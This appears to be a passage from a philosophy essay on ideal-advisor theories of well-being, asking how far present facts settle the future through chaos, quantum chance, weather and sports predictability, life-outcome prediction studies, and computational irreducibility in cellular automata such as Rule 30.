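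Many predictions can be made without reproducing the process they describe. Lonnie-Plus can use physiology to work out that milk would make Lonnie feel worse, and an economist can estimate how a thousand shoppers will respond to a price without modelling each one. A more abstract model of a person might likewise represent her misery without being miserable, just as a weather model represents rain without producing any. It is uncertain whether this would work for every life, partly because nobody knows what makes a model conscious.

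If the only accurate calculation of what a life would be like contained a conscious copy of the person, an advisor could not calculate the life without someone living it. To compare the 1,024 courses open to a person with ten yes-or-no decisions, the advisor would need 1,024 such copies. An oracle could do without one of them by looking ahead at the life the person will in fact lead. None of this counts against ideal advisors as a standard, because an imaginary advisor harms nobody.

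### Choices that no advisor has already made

Campbell quotes an objection J. David Velleman made to Brandt's theory. Velleman argues that nobody can know everything, so a person who did would need a different psychology. Many different psychological changes could make this possible, and the resulting advisors might want different things.

A student might be torn between medicine and life in a convent. One fully informed version of her spends years in hospitals before she reads the mystics, and comes to value relieving pain above everything else. Another reads the mystics first and comes to value prayer. By the end, both know all the same facts, including every fact about the future, so more information would not settle their disagreement.

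If the two were trying to discover something independent of them both, we could ask which method of becoming informed was more reliable. David Enoch made this point in 2005 with the example of a watch. It makes sense to check the battery because a watch with a good battery is more likely to show the right time. If the right time were whatever the watch showed, there would be no such reason to check. A theory on which the advisor's recommendation *makes* something good has the same difficulty explaining why one fully informed version is a better authority than another. Railton can avoid this difficulty where facts about a person's body and tastes settle what is good for her, as they do for Lonnie. It is less clear that such facts settle the student's case.

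The student could choose the version that developed as she would like to develop. But she may be torn about that as well, and if her present wishes decide the matter, she can't be mistaken about them. Asking what she would wish if she were fully informed doesn't help, because she would again have to choose which fully informed version to ask.

Rosati made the related complaint that full-information theories identify a person with her current motives and so cannot properly address the question of what kind of person to be. Beaulieu (1997) replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that a person's ideals can count among her motives. That would help someone whose ideals conflict with her cravings, but not the student, who has two ideals.

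Some philosophers who think that nothing is good for a person independently of her attitudes conclude that she has to make such a choice herself. On this view, the student partly settles what she values by choosing medicine, rather than guessing at a decision her ideal self has already made. An oracle might foresee that she will choose medicine, but that prediction is not a reason for her to choose it. She could even learn that every fully informed version of herself would be cruel, and decide not to become like them.

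But the versions may agree about many things. Hardly any of them would advise the student to spend her life counting blades of grass, or to drink poison when she is thirsty. A defender of ideal advisors could say that a life is better for her if all the fully informed versions prefer it, and that where they disagree, neither life is better. The theory would then give an answer in every case, but its answer to the student's hardest choice would not settle what she should do.

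## How much of the future present facts settle

If the facts at kick-off already settle who will win the final, the present-information advisor can work out everything the oracle knows about the result. How much the present settles is partly a question for physics. Researchers have also studied this by measuring how well people can predict the weather, sport, hit songs and how a childhood will go.

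### Laplace's intellect

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knows, at a single moment, all the forces in nature and the position of everything in it. (It would presumably also need to know how fast everything is moving.) If it could analyse all this, he wrote, "nothing would be uncertain" for it, and it would see the future as plainly as the past. This intellect, now known as Laplace's demon, resembles the present-information advisor because it can know the future only by working it out from the present.

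The essay *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility* divides what the intellect needs into laws, data and computation. A present-information advisor has the laws and the data by definition. Whether any calculation could finish before the match does is a separate problem, so suppose for now that she can calculate anything as fast as she likes. The remaining question is whether complete data about the present would be enough to predict the result.

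Laplace did not think that anyone could predict like this. As the essay points out, he says that a molecule of air follows a path as certain as a planet's, and that the only difference between them comes from our ignorance. He wanted a theory of probability because people have to cope with that ignorance. On his view, the only objective chances would be 0 and 1.

### Small errors that grow

A process is chaotic if tiny differences in how it starts quickly grow into large differences in how it continues. Chaos doesn't require randomness. One example is to start with a number *x* between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replace it with 4*x*(1 − *x*). The rule fixes every later number exactly, but slightly different starting numbers soon lead to very different results.

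| Step | Starting from 0.300 | Starting from 0.301 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.301 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.538 | 0.533 | 0.004 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.018 | 0.005 |
| 6 | 0.321 | 0.258 | 0.063 |
| 8 | 0.448 | 0.719 | 0.271 |

The difference grows unevenly, but on average it doubles at each step. Eight exact doublings of 0.001 would give 0.256, which is close to the last figure in the table.

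A change of variable shows where the doubling comes from. Any *x* between 0 and 1 can be written as sin²(π*u*), where *u* is also between 0 and 1. Because 4 sin²(*a*) cos²(*a*) = sin²(2*a*), each step doubles *u*, and the whole-number part of the result can be dropped without changing *x*. Doubling a number in binary moves its digits one place to the left, just as multiplying by ten does in decimal. Each step therefore discards the leading binary digit of *u* and moves the next one to the front.

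Someone who knows *u* to 50 binary digits knows it to about one part in a quadrillion. After 50 steps she has used them all, and the next number depends entirely on digits she doesn't have. Measuring *u* a thousand times more accurately would give her only about ten more digits, and so about ten more steps.

This severely limits people, whose measurements are never exact, but not an advisor who knows every fact about the present, since her starting value contains no error to double. So chaos alone gives no reason to think an oracle would know anything she doesn't. But it does mean that "every fact up to now" has to include extremely precise facts. To name the winner of next year's final, she might need to know the positions of air molecules to hundreds of digits.

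To predict the sequence forever, she would need infinitely many digits. Someone who doubts that physical quantities have infinitely many digits could argue that the later digits don't exist yet. The future would then be partly open even though the rule is deterministic.

### Chance that no data removes

Quantum physics raises a different problem. Of two uranium atoms in exactly the same state, one may decay this afternoon and the other in a billion years. On the usual understanding of quantum theory, nothing about the atoms or their surroundings today explains the difference, and each has the same probability of decaying in any given hour. Better measurements would let someone predict more of the 4*x*(1 − *x*) sequence, but they would not help predict when either atom will decay.

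Some physicists reject this understanding. In David Bohm's version of quantum theory, particles always have exact positions, which help to determine when an atom decays. People could never learn these positions accurately enough to improve on the usual probabilities. But the positions are present facts, so a present-information advisor would know them and could predict the decay. In the many-worlds version, the atom decays this afternoon on some branches of reality and not on others, so the question "Will it decay this afternoon?" has no single answer, even for an oracle. Ordinary experiments don't distinguish between these versions, because they all imply the same observable probabilities.

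Even if quantum chance is real, it affects the final only if it can change something as large as the flight of a ball. The random behaviour of individual atoms usually averages out in large objects, but chaos can magnify a small difference before that happens. A difference the width of an atom, roughly a ten-billionth of a metre, would need only about 30 doublings to reach ten centimetres, which is enough to turn a goal into a shot against the post.

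The facts at kick-off therefore leave the result to chance if there is real chance at small scales and small differences grow fast enough during the match. These differences have more time to grow over a longer wait, so an advisor who speaks a year before the final would probably have to leave more to chance than one who speaks as the players walk out.

### Two weeks of weather

Researchers have studied the growth of small errors most closely in the weather. They have long held that nobody can forecast day-to-day weather more than about two weeks ahead. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces this limit to a 1966 study by Charney and colleagues, although people often credit it to Edward Lorenz, who made the "butterfly effect" famous. The 1966 study used an early computer model of the atmosphere. Errors in the model doubled every five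 days, which suggested a limit of about two weeks.

Lorenz's 1969 work seemed to make the limit firmer. If errors grow fastest in the smallest features of the weather and then spread to larger ones, each improvement in measurement helps less than the one before. If the first improvement adds a week to the forecast, the next half a week, the next a quarter, and so on, the total gain never exceeds two weeks. In the 4*x*(1 − *x*) sequence, by contrast, every extra digit adds a whole step to the forecast. Critics later argued that Lorenz's model left out processes it needed to measure the limit, and he came to agree. Newer models give somewhat longer limits, such as 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 within them.

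Vonich and Hakim tested the limit with GraphCast, a machine-learning model trained on past weather. They chose 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020. For each one, they gave GraphCast a standard reconstruction of the atmosphere and had it forecast the following days. They then compared the forecast with the actual weather, calculated how each starting value had contributed to the error, adjusted the values slightly and ran the forecast again. Once the forecast matched two days of weather well, they extended the period three days at a time.

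The adjusted starting conditions reduced the error in ten-day forecasts by an average of 86 percent, and by at least 77 percent in every case. For 61 of the starting times, Vonich and Hakim extended the adjustments to cover 32 days. The new forecasts were about as accurate after 15 days as the ordinary ones after five. For large-scale pressure patterns, they remained useful by a common standard for 27.5 days and measurably better than the ordinary forecasts for 33. The adjustments were no larger than the typical errors in such reconstructions.

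But nobody could have made these forecasts in 2020, because the method uses the weather of the following weeks to choose the starting conditions. Like the oracle, Vonich and Hakim knew that weather, and they worked back from it to a state of the atmosphere that would lead to the right result. They show that such a state exists in the model, but acknowledge that they don't show that anyone could find it in time.

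Vonich and Hakim might also have found starting conditions that offset GraphCast's errors instead of ones closer to the truth. The starting conditions contain only about 1.6 percent as many numbers as the 32 days of weather, so they can't store all of that weather. To test further, Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted conditions to a different model, Pangu-Weather. The adjustments reduced GraphCast's error four days ahead by 62 percent, but they reduced Pangu-Weather's by only 21 percent and made some of its forecasts worse. Pangu-Weather cannot use all of the adjusted data, which may explain part of the gap, but Vonich and Hakim accept that their adjustments partly compensate for GraphCast's errors.

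The version of GraphCast that Vonich and Hakim used also divides the world into squares about 110 kilometres wide at the equator, so it can't represent a single thunderstorm. It may therefore miss the rapid growth of small errors that led people to expect a two-week limit on forecasts. Vonich and Hakim suggest instead that small disturbances affect large weather systems less than people thought, since the forecasts matched the real atmosphere and not just another simulation.

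If they are right, imperfect data about today could be enough to predict large-scale weather for a month. An advisor with perfect data doesn't need them to be right, because even a strict two-week limit would apply only to people whose data contain some error, however small. Only chance in the atmosphere itself could limit her.

### How often the better team wins

Lopez, Matthews and Baumer (2017), in *How often does the best team win?*, compared the predictability of the four major North American sports leagues. They collected betting odds for more than 55,000 games, mostly from 2006 to 2016, and converted them into probabilities. They used these to estimate how strong each team was in each week and how much it gained from playing at home. They then simulated 1,000 games in each league between randomly chosen teams. They defined the "better" team as the one with the higher probability of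 winning before the game.

Even the strongest team in a league often doesn't finish the season in first place. *Randomness in Competitions* (2012) estimates how often it would finish with the best record.

| League | Median chance that the better team wins at a neutral ground | Chance that the strongest team has the best season record |
|---|---|---|
| NBA (basketball) | 67 percent | 45 percent |
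| NFL (American football) | 64 percent | 30 percent |
| NHL (ice hockey) | 57 percent | 32 percent |
| MLB (baseball) | 56 percent | 31 percent |

Baseball teams are so close in strength that a 162-game regular season isn't long enough for luck to even out. Lopez and colleagues calculate that baseball would need play-off series of about 75 games to favour the best teams as much as basketball's play-offs do.

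They treat the betting probabilities as the true ones because those probabilities match the results. Teams with a 60 percent chance, according to the odds, win about 60 percent of the time. This is a good test of whether the odds are biased, but it can't show that they are objective chances. If the odds give A a 60 percent chance in each of 100 matches, a better-informed person might see that A has a 90 percent chance in 50 of them and a 30 percent chance in the other 50. A would still win about 60 of the 100, which matches the odds. Laplace's intellect would see 60 certain wins and 40 certain defeats, and the odds would still match the results.

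The difference matters to the fan with her ticket. It was worth 10 on average if she went by the odds and 30 if she followed an oracle. The better-informed person buys it only in the matches where A has a 90 percent chance, gaining an average of 40 in those and nothing in the others, for an overall average of 20. In this example, information about the present adds 10 to the average, half of the 20 that foreknowledge would add.

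Some of what looks like luck in a baseball model's results may be information about the present that the model lacks. Lopez and colleagues compared their model's predictions with betting odds. Given one game that the home team won and another that the home team lost, the odds favoured the winning home team more strongly 60.5 percent of the time, while the model did so 57.3 percent of the time. In the other three leagues, the model did about as well as the odds. Lopez and colleagues think the likely reason is that their model ignores who is going to pitch, which can change from one game to the next and which bettors know before the game.

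One tournament is much weaker evidence about predictability than thousands of games. NHPR's *Spain is the 2026 World Cup champion* (2026) reports that Argentina reached the final as the top-ranked team in the world and lost 1–0 to Spain after extra time. Anyone who picked the champion by ranking would have been wrong, but not necessarily unreasonable. A team with a 75 percent chance of winning each of five knockout matches wins all five only about 24 percent of the time, so even a clear favourite usually fails to win the tournament.

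A late red card decided the match. Argentina's Enzo Fernández was sent off in stoppage time, leaving his team with ten players for extra time, and Ferran Torres then scored for Spain. The world ranking could not have included the red card, but that doesn't settle whether an advisor who knew the exact state of every player at kick-off could have predicted it. Such events matter more in close matches, and finals are often close. According to FIFA's *Spain complete unprecedented global double* (2026), five of the last six men's World Cup finals have gone to extra time.

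### The same songs in eight worlds

Nobody can replay the World Cup to see whether Spain would win again. Salganik, Dodds and Watts came closer to this with their Music Lab experiment, which ran the same competition several times at once (*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, 2006). They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and let them listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them from one to five stars and download them.

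The researchers put some participants in an independent group, where they saw only the names of the songs and bands. They randomly divided the others among eight "worlds", where people could also see how often earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song. Every song began with no downloads. The researchers ran the experiment twice. The first time, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. The second time, they appeared in a single column, with the most popular at the top for participants in the eight worlds.

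A song's share of downloads in the independent group measured its quality. The best songs by this measure rarely did badly in the eight worlds, and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. A song's share varied more between the worlds than between random halves of the independent group. These differences were larger in the second experiment, where popularity was easier to see. A few early downloads drew attention to a song and led to more downloads, so small differences could grow, much as they do in a chaotic process.

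Salganik and colleagues conclude that this unpredictability is inherent in the process and that knowing more about the songs or the participants would not remove it, but their evidence supports a narrower conclusion. The random division made the groups in the eight worlds alike on average, but each group contained different people, who arrived at different times. In one world, someone who loved a particular band might have arrived early enough to influence many others, while a similar fan in another world arrived too late. An advisor who knew every participant's tastes and when each would arrive might have predicted all eight rankings.

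The experiment is strong evidence that people can't predict a hit from its quality and a general description of the audience. It would have shown that complete information isn't enough either only if the eight groups had been identical in every detail, including the participants' moods, and had still produced different rankings.

### Predicting a childhood

Life outcomes are closer than hit songs to what ideal advisors advise about. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams used data from a long-running study of American families to predict six outcomes for children and their households, including school grades, eviction and whether a parent or other main caregiver lost a job. The teams used modern machine-learning methods, but their best predictions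 were only slightly better than those of a simple statistical model. The size of the errors depended much more on the family than on the team's method.

The teams had to predict each child's grade average at 15 from 12,942 pieces of information about the family, collected between the child's birth and the age of nine. They could train their models on 2,121 children whose grades they knew. On a scale where 0 means no better than guessing the average for everyone and 1 means perfect prediction, the best model scored 0.19.

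To find out why, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families. They divide the average squared error of a prediction into two parts:

E[(*Y* − *f*(*X*))²] = E[Var(*Y* | *X*)] + E[(*f*(*X*) − E(*Y* | *X*))²].

*Y* is the child's actual grade average, *X* is the data about her family, and *f*(*X*) is the prediction. The first term on the right measures how much grades vary among children whose data are identical. Lundberg and colleagues call it irreducible error, because no method of prediction can remove it without different data. The other term, which they call learning error, measures how far the prediction is from the true average for those children.

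Suppose two children have identical data, but one has an average of 2 and the other an average of 4. The best prediction for both is 3, which leaves a mean squared error of 1. If the data had also included something that distinguished them, a model could have predicted both correctly, and the supposedly irreducible error would have been 0.

The interviews uncovered several things that were missing from the data. The model predicted an average of 3.04 for a girl the researchers call Lola, but she had 3.75. When she was young and her mother was in difficulty, an elderly neighbour got her ready for school each morning, which the survey did not record. For another girl, Hennessey, the model predicted 2.71, but her average was 1.25. At nine she had said she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer available. They fought physically, and her mother sometimes threw her out of the house.

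Other events happened too late for the survey. Bella's father died unexpectedly after she was nine, her mother became depressed, and Bella began to struggle at school. Charles attended an online school from the basement for one term, often played video games there, and reported an average of 1.75 instead of the predicted 3.15. Lundberg and colleagues say that nobody could have measured these events in time. That is true, but some of their causes may already have been measurable. An advisor who knew every fact when the child was nine might have foreseen a death years later from a disease that was already present, but could not have foreseen one that depended on real chance.

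More questions would reduce irreducible error but make it harder to learn from the answers. Even if each of the 12,942 pieces of information had only two possible values, there would be more combinations than people who have ever lived. A model therefore has to estimate what usually happens to children like Bella from data on children who differ from her in many ways. An advisor who already knows the laws of nature avoids this problem because she doesn't have to learn from samples.

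Sara McLanahan, one of the researchers behind the project, said that either luck plays a major part in people's lives or social scientists' theories leave out important variables (Princeton SPIA, 2020). She thought it was too early to know which. A present-information advisor would know all the missing variables that concern the present, so she would know less than the oracle only where outcomes depend on real luck.

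### What would count as evidence of a limit

The low scores therefore don't show how well someone with perfect data would do. In *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, Yan and Rahal (2024) argue that outcomes are predictable or unpredictable only relative to the information someone has. Predictions may be poor because researchers measured the outcome badly, measured its causes badly or not at all, or used the wrong model to connect them. Any error that remained after they fixed all of these problems would mark the true limit of prediction. Yan and Rahal conclude that researchers can't know where that limit is, because they can't tell whether they have fixed everything.

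Yan and Rahal's category of remaining error combines two things that an ideal advisor theory has to separate. Some data may be impossible for people to collect, and some outcomes may be genuinely random. Both would limit researchers permanently, but a present-information advisor has even the data that nobody can collect, so only the randomness would limit her.

Successful forecasts are more informative than failed ones. If forecasters repeatedly predicted children's grades accurately six years in advance, this would show that facts available at the time largely settled those grades. When forecasts fail, the result may have depended on chance, or the forecasters may have missed something. To narrow this down, researchers can add different kinds of data and see whether predictions keep improving. If the score for grades stayed near 0.19 after they had added medical records, detailed accounts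 of family life and much larger samples, chance would become a more likely explanation, though not a certain one, because the next kind of data might still help. Yan and Rahal give the example of epigenetic data, which record chemical changes that affect how genes work, and which researchers have only recently been able to collect on a useful scale.

Stronger evidence would come from starting the same process repeatedly in exactly the same state. If the results differed, the starting state could not have settled them. This is impossible with a childhood or a World Cup final. Physicists can do something like it with atoms, although a follower of Bohm will reply that the atoms' hidden positions were different.

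Evidence other than failed predictions could also support a limit. Suppose physicists had good reason to believe in quantum chance, and could show that differences as small as those it produces grow large enough during a match to change who wins. They would then know that the facts at kick-off did not settle the result, even if they had never tried to predict one. Yan and Rahal are right that low accuracy can't establish a limit, but this kind of argument would not require removing every other source of error first.

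The answer may also differ between questions about the same person. Yan and Rahal remark that it is easier to predict how someone will vote at the next election than three elections from now, and that *whether* she will have a child may be easier to predict than *when*. An advisor needs to look only a few hours ahead to say what someone should drink this afternoon, but to say which career would make that person's whole life go best, the advisor needs to know about decades in which small differences can grow and chance events can intervene.

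## Whether calculation can reach an outcome faster than the process does

Suppose that nothing happens by chance, and that the advisor has perfect data about the present and knows the exact laws of nature. The data and the laws together determine who will win the final, but she still has to work out who that is. Whether she can do this before the match ends depends on how many steps the calculation needs and how fast she can do them.

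Some processes have shortcuts. Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), in *Setting the Demons Loose*, gives the example of a population that starts with one bacterium, where every bacterium divides once per generation and none dies. Finding its size after 20 generations by adding one for each division takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 additions, but doubling the total once per generation takes only 20 steps. Repeated squaring is faster still because it skips most of the generations. Four squarings lead from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, and multiplying 65,536 by 16 gives the answer, 1,048,576.

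The position of an ideal pendulum at time *t* is *A* cos(ω*t*), where *A* is the size of the swing and ω depends on how quickly it swings, so people can calculate it without following the earlier swings. But nobody has a formula like this for the ball in a pinball machine, so to find out where it will be after a minute, people have to play the game or simulate it bump by bump. Someone may discover a formula one day, if one exists.

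### Two simple rules

Researchers often study this question with cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change colour in steps according to a fixed rule. In the simplest kind, each cell in a row is black or white, and its colour depends on the cell directly above it and that cell's two neighbours. There are eight ways to colour these three cells, and a rule assigns black or white to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The physicist Stephen Wolfram numbered them from 0 to 255.

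Under Rule 90, a cell is black if exactly one of the cells to its upper left and upper right is black. Under Rule 30, a cell is black if the cell to its upper left is black and the other two above it are white, or if the cell to its upper left is white and at least one of the other two is black. Starting from a single black cell, the two rules give these rows, where 1 is black and 0 is white.

| Row | Rule 90 | Rule 30 |
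|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 101 | 111 |
| 2 | 10001 | 11001 |
| 3 | 1010101 | 1101111 |
| 4 | 100000001 | 110010001 |
| 5 | 10100000101 | 11011110111 |

Rule 90 has a shortcut. Suppose every other cell of row *n*, starting at the left-hand end, is numbered from *j* = 0 to *n*. Cell *j* is black if the binomial coefficient C(*n*, *j*), the number of ways to choose *j* things from *n*, is odd. The cells in between are white. For row 4 the coefficients are 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1, so only the two end cells are black. The formula works because each binomial coefficient is the sum of two coefficients for the row above, and a sum of two numbers is odd exactly when one is odd and the other even.

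We can tell whether the coefficient is odd or even without calculating it. C(*n*, *j*) is odd if *n* has a 1 in every binary place where *j* has a 1, and even otherwise. In binary, 1,000 is 1111101000 and 40 is 0000101000, so cell 40 of row 1,000 is black. Cell 41 is white, because 41 ends in a 1 where 1,000 has a 0. This takes ten digit comparisons, whereas running the rule to row 1,000 means working out 1,002,000 cells.

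Nobody knows a comparable formula for Rule 30, and nobody knows whether a shortcut exists or how to look for one systematically. Zenil, Soler-Toscano and Joosten (2011), in *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability*, stress that the difficulty doesn't come from measurement or sensitivity to small errors, since the rule and the first row are known exactly.

The pattern's disorder is weak evidence that no shortcut exists. Rule 90 also produces random-looking rows if its first row is random, but its formula still works. A later cell is black exactly when an odd number of the black cells in the first row would each have made it black on their own.

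### Defining a process with no shortcut

In *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* (1985), Wolfram treats physical processes as computations and points out that computers are physical systems too. One can calculate what a physical system will do by simulating each step, and he conjectures that in most cases there is no other way. He calls such processes computationally irreducible. By this informal definition, a cellular automaton is irreducible if the only way to find row *n* is to work out all the rows before it.

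Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, argue that requiring a program to produce every earlier state is too strict if taken literally. Suppose a programmer runs Rule 30 with black and white swapped, then swaps them back at the end. Her program produces only the negatives of the earlier rows, but nobody would call it a shortcut. A definition has to count such a program as following essentially the same path as Rule 30.

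They also consider requiring that row *n* itself be complicated, or that it take a long time to produce from its shortest description. Neither requirement would work for processes that give only a yes or no at each stage, because either answer is simple, however hard it was to find.

Their own definition has three parts.

1. An *enumerating machine* is a program that, given any *n*, works out rows 1 to *n* in order. It is *efficient* if no other enumerating machine is faster by more than a constant factor.
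2. A program *approximates* an enumerating machine if it produces a series of intermediate results, one for each row, and a fixed translator can turn each result into the corresponding row. The translator must take much less time than an efficient enumerating machine takes per row on average.
3. An automaton is irreducible if every program that can find row *n* for every *n* approximates an enumerating machine.

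From this they prove that no program can find the rows of an irreducible automaton essentially faster than simulation does. Suppose a program finds row *n* for every *n*. By the definition, its intermediate results can be translated into rows. Adding a translator that writes out each row as the program runs produces an enumerating machine. The translations add very little time, so this machine is about as fast as the original program. No enumerating machine is faster than an efficient one by more than a constant factor, so the original program can't be essentially faster than an efficient one either.

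The definition needed some repair because each row of Rule 30 is longer than the last, and writing a row out takes about as long as working it out from the row above. A translator therefore couldn't do its job in much less time. Zwirn (2013), in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, gives the translator more time, up to a constant multiple of the average time per stage of the fastest possible program. He also distinguishes strong irreducibility, where no *n* has a shortcut, from a weaker kind, where infinitely many *n* have none. For example, a sequence could take its odd-numbered terms from a strongly irreducible process and have 1 for every even-numbered term. Half its terms would be easy to predict, but it would still be irreducible in the weaker sense.

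Both versions concern general methods that work for every *n*. Zwirn and Delahaye note that for a single question, the fastest program is always one that just prints the answer. If B is going to win the final, that program is "print B", and it exists whether or not anyone knows it is the right one. An oracle who has seen the match could write it immediately, but the present-information advisor first has to work out who will win.

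### What mathematicians have proved

Some problems have minimum running times. According to the time hierarchy theorem, for example, a computer can solve some problems in roughly *n*² log² *n* steps but not in *n*², where *n* is the size of the input. Zwirn and Delahaye use the theorem to show that nobody can greatly speed up a universal machine, which is one that can imitate any other computer given the right input. A large enough speed-up would let it solve some of these problems in less than their minimum time.

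Matthew Cook proved that a cellular automaton called Rule 110 is universal, meaning that with a suitable first row it can carry out any computation a computer can. This makes a general shortcut seem unlikely, but universality alone doesn't show that Rule 110 is irreducible. It might need many more steps than an ordinary computer for the same computation, and a shortcut could skip some of the extra steps. Zwirn (2023) writes in *Explaining Emergence* that the irreducibility of Rule 110 remains to be proved.

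Rule 30 is likewise only a candidate, and such guesses can be unreliable. Zwirn and Delahaye's list of candidates also includes powers of 2 written in decimal. But Zwirn points out in his 2013 paper that a program can calculate powers of 3 without going through all the smaller ones, because 3²ⁿ = 3ⁿ × 3ⁿ. The same method works for powers of 2, as in the bacteria example.

A process can also look irreducible because of the way someone describes it. Zwirn mentions work by Reisinger and colleagues, who took a game with a known shortcut and rewrote its rules in an equivalent form that appeared to have none. Conversely, someone might find a description of Rule 30 that makes it easy to predict.

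In another process, Langton's ant moves around a grid of black and white squares. It turns left on a white square and right on a black one, then changes the square's colour and moves forward one square. Its path looks random for about 10,000 steps, then starts to repeat a pattern of 104 steps that carries it away in a straight line. People discovered this pattern only by running the process, but anyone who knows it can work out where the ant will be after a billion steps with a little arithmetic.

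According to Tabatabaei Ghomi, Wolfram conjectures that every process, natural or artificial, is universal unless it settles into a constant or oscillating pattern. Researchers have shown this for only a few automata, and nobody has shown that a football match is irreducible. Rule 90 fits the conjecture badly, since it is easy to predict even though it does not settle into such a pattern.

### The prize for Rule 30

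In 2019 Wolfram offered a $10,000 prize for an answer to each of three questions about the middle column of Rule 30 (Silicon UK, *Stephen Wolfram announces 30000 in prizes in Rule 30 contest*). The questions are whether the column always remains non-periodic, whether black and white cells occur equally often in it on average, and whether computing its *n*th cell requires effort at least proportional to *n*. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (2019), Wolfram reports that the column does not become periodic in the first billion steps, but says that only a proof could show that it never does.

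The question about effort is the closest to irreducibility, though a positive answer would not establish it. Running the rule directly takes on the order of *n*² cell updates, or about a trillion for the millionth cell. A proof that the effort must be at least proportional to *n* would not rule out a method that needs only about a million operations for that cell. A negative answer would mean that an even faster method exists for at least some cells.

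Papers from September 2026 leave all three questions open. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (2026) shows that the middle column never settles permanently on one colour, but it doesn't rule out longer repeating patterns. *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* (2026) gives a fast way to look up cells along a diagonal once someone has worked out a description of that diagonal. But each cell of the middle column lies on a different diagonal, and the paper doesn't prove a minimum amount of computation for working out a description.

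*Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) gives a minimum size for one simple kind of shortcut. The shortcut is a machine that reads the binary digits of *n* from last to first and gives the colour of cell *n* in the middle column. Its only memory is which of a fixed number of states it is in. To be right for every cell, it would need at least 8,191 states. A bigger machine of this kind might still work, and so might a completely different method.

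### When only the winner matters

The fan with her ticket only wants to know who will win, not where every player will be at every moment. This suggests an objection to the claim that irreducible processes are unpredictable, because a less detailed description of a process can be easier to predict than the process itself.

Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld explored this with a method called coarse-graining. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, treated each block as one large cell, and looked for a simpler rule for the large cells. Tabatabaei Ghomi reports that Israeli and Goldenfeld could redescribe patterns from apparently irreducible automata, such as Rule 110, as patterns from predictable ones, such as Rule 0, which makes every cell white.

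Some outcomes can be ruled out without running the process. In the cellular automaton Rule 110, a cell is white (0) if the three cells above it are 000, 100 or 111, and black (1) otherwise. The pattern 01010 can therefore never appear after the first row. If it did, the white cell in the middle would need 100 above it, because neither 000 nor 111 fits with the two cells to its left. The black cell to its right would then need 001 above it, so the last cell would have either 010 or 011 above it, and both of these make a cell black.

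Suppose we divide the rows into blocks of five cells and call a block "black" if it is 01010 and "white" otherwise. Every block after the first row is white, as under Rule 0. We can therefore know that every block in the trillionth row is white without running the automaton, but we learn almost nothing about which cells are black.

Coarse-graining has had less success with Rule 30. Zwirn says it seems impossible to apply, and Zenil and colleagues say that in many cases it can predict at most a few steps ahead. They add that even where a coarse description has worked so far, there is no general way to be sure it will work for every first row and any number of steps.

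"Who wins?" is also a coarse question, because it divides all the ways the match could go into just two groups. If A is far stronger than B, almost any course of play leads to a win for A, and the advisor can ignore the details. But if the teams are close, the winner may depend on thousands of small movements, so a question with only two possible answers can still require all the details. Wolfram's prize question about effort concerns the colour of a single cell, and nobody has proved that a shortcut exists even for that.

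Coarse-graining therefore helps if patterns at the level of teams, such as the effects of fitness and tactics, let the advisor ignore individual movements. But these patterns may favour team A without determining whether it wins.

### How accurate a prediction has to be

Tabatabaei Ghomi's main objection is that irreducibility rules out only prediction that works for all cases, for an unlimited time, or with perfect precision and certainty, which are standards that science never meets. A process could be irreducible in this sense and still be predictable enough for any practical purpose.

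The length of a process matters because the formal definition of irreducibility concerns what happens as *n* grows without limit. Suppose someone calculates the number of bacteria by doubling it for each generation, and each doubling takes her 100 operations. Nine generations take her 900 operations, whereas counting every division takes only 511. At ten generations she needs 1,000 operations and counting needs 1,023, and from then on her method is faster. So a method can be faster for short processes even if it is slower in the long run. The definition also ignores constant factors, so a program could be a thousand times faster than a simulation of an irreducible process for every *n*. Because a final has a fixed length, a theorem about unlimited *n* can't show that nobody could predict its result early.

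Approximate answers can also be much easier to find than exact ones. No known method always finds the shortest route through many towns in a reasonable time, but fast methods can find routes that are nearly as short. Tabatabaei Ghomi mentions an experiment in which an amoeba found approximate solutions to this problem.

To show that prediction is a matter of degree, he uses the Brier score, a measure of how accurate forecasts are. If a forecaster gives outcome *j* a probability of *pᵢⱼ* on occasion *i*, her score over *n* occasions is

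B = (1/*n*) Σᵢ Σⱼ (*pᵢⱼ* − *Eᵢⱼ*)²,

where *Eᵢⱼ* is 1 if the outcome happens and 0 if it doesn't. With two possible outcomes, a perfect forecaster scores 0 and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 2. Someone who picks the right outcome 60 percent of the time, and is 60 percent confident each time, scores 0.48. Someone who makes the same picks with 90 percent confidence scores 0.66, which is worse even than the 0.5 she would get by giving each outcome a 50 percent chance.

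The fan can also benefit from an imperfect forecast, as she did from the tipster who was right 80 percent of the time. A rough calculation that was equally reliable would help her just as much, even if the match was irreducible and no calculation could be more reliable than that.

This is a good reason not to reject an advisor as a guide just because she can't calculate everything exactly. It is less relevant to an advisor who serves as a standard, because if the best option is whatever she recommends, she must never recommend the wrong ticket. The philosopher Mark Bedau, who uses irreducibility to explain how surprising large-scale behaviour arises from simple parts, later specified that an *accurate and complete* derivation of that behaviour requires simulation. Tabatabaei Ghomi replies that this qualification makes the idea trivial, because nobody ever predicts a real system completely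 and with perfect accuracy. But ideal advisors are imaginary, and philosophers already give them perfect data, so it would be odd to excuse them from perfect accuracy because scientists can't achieve it.

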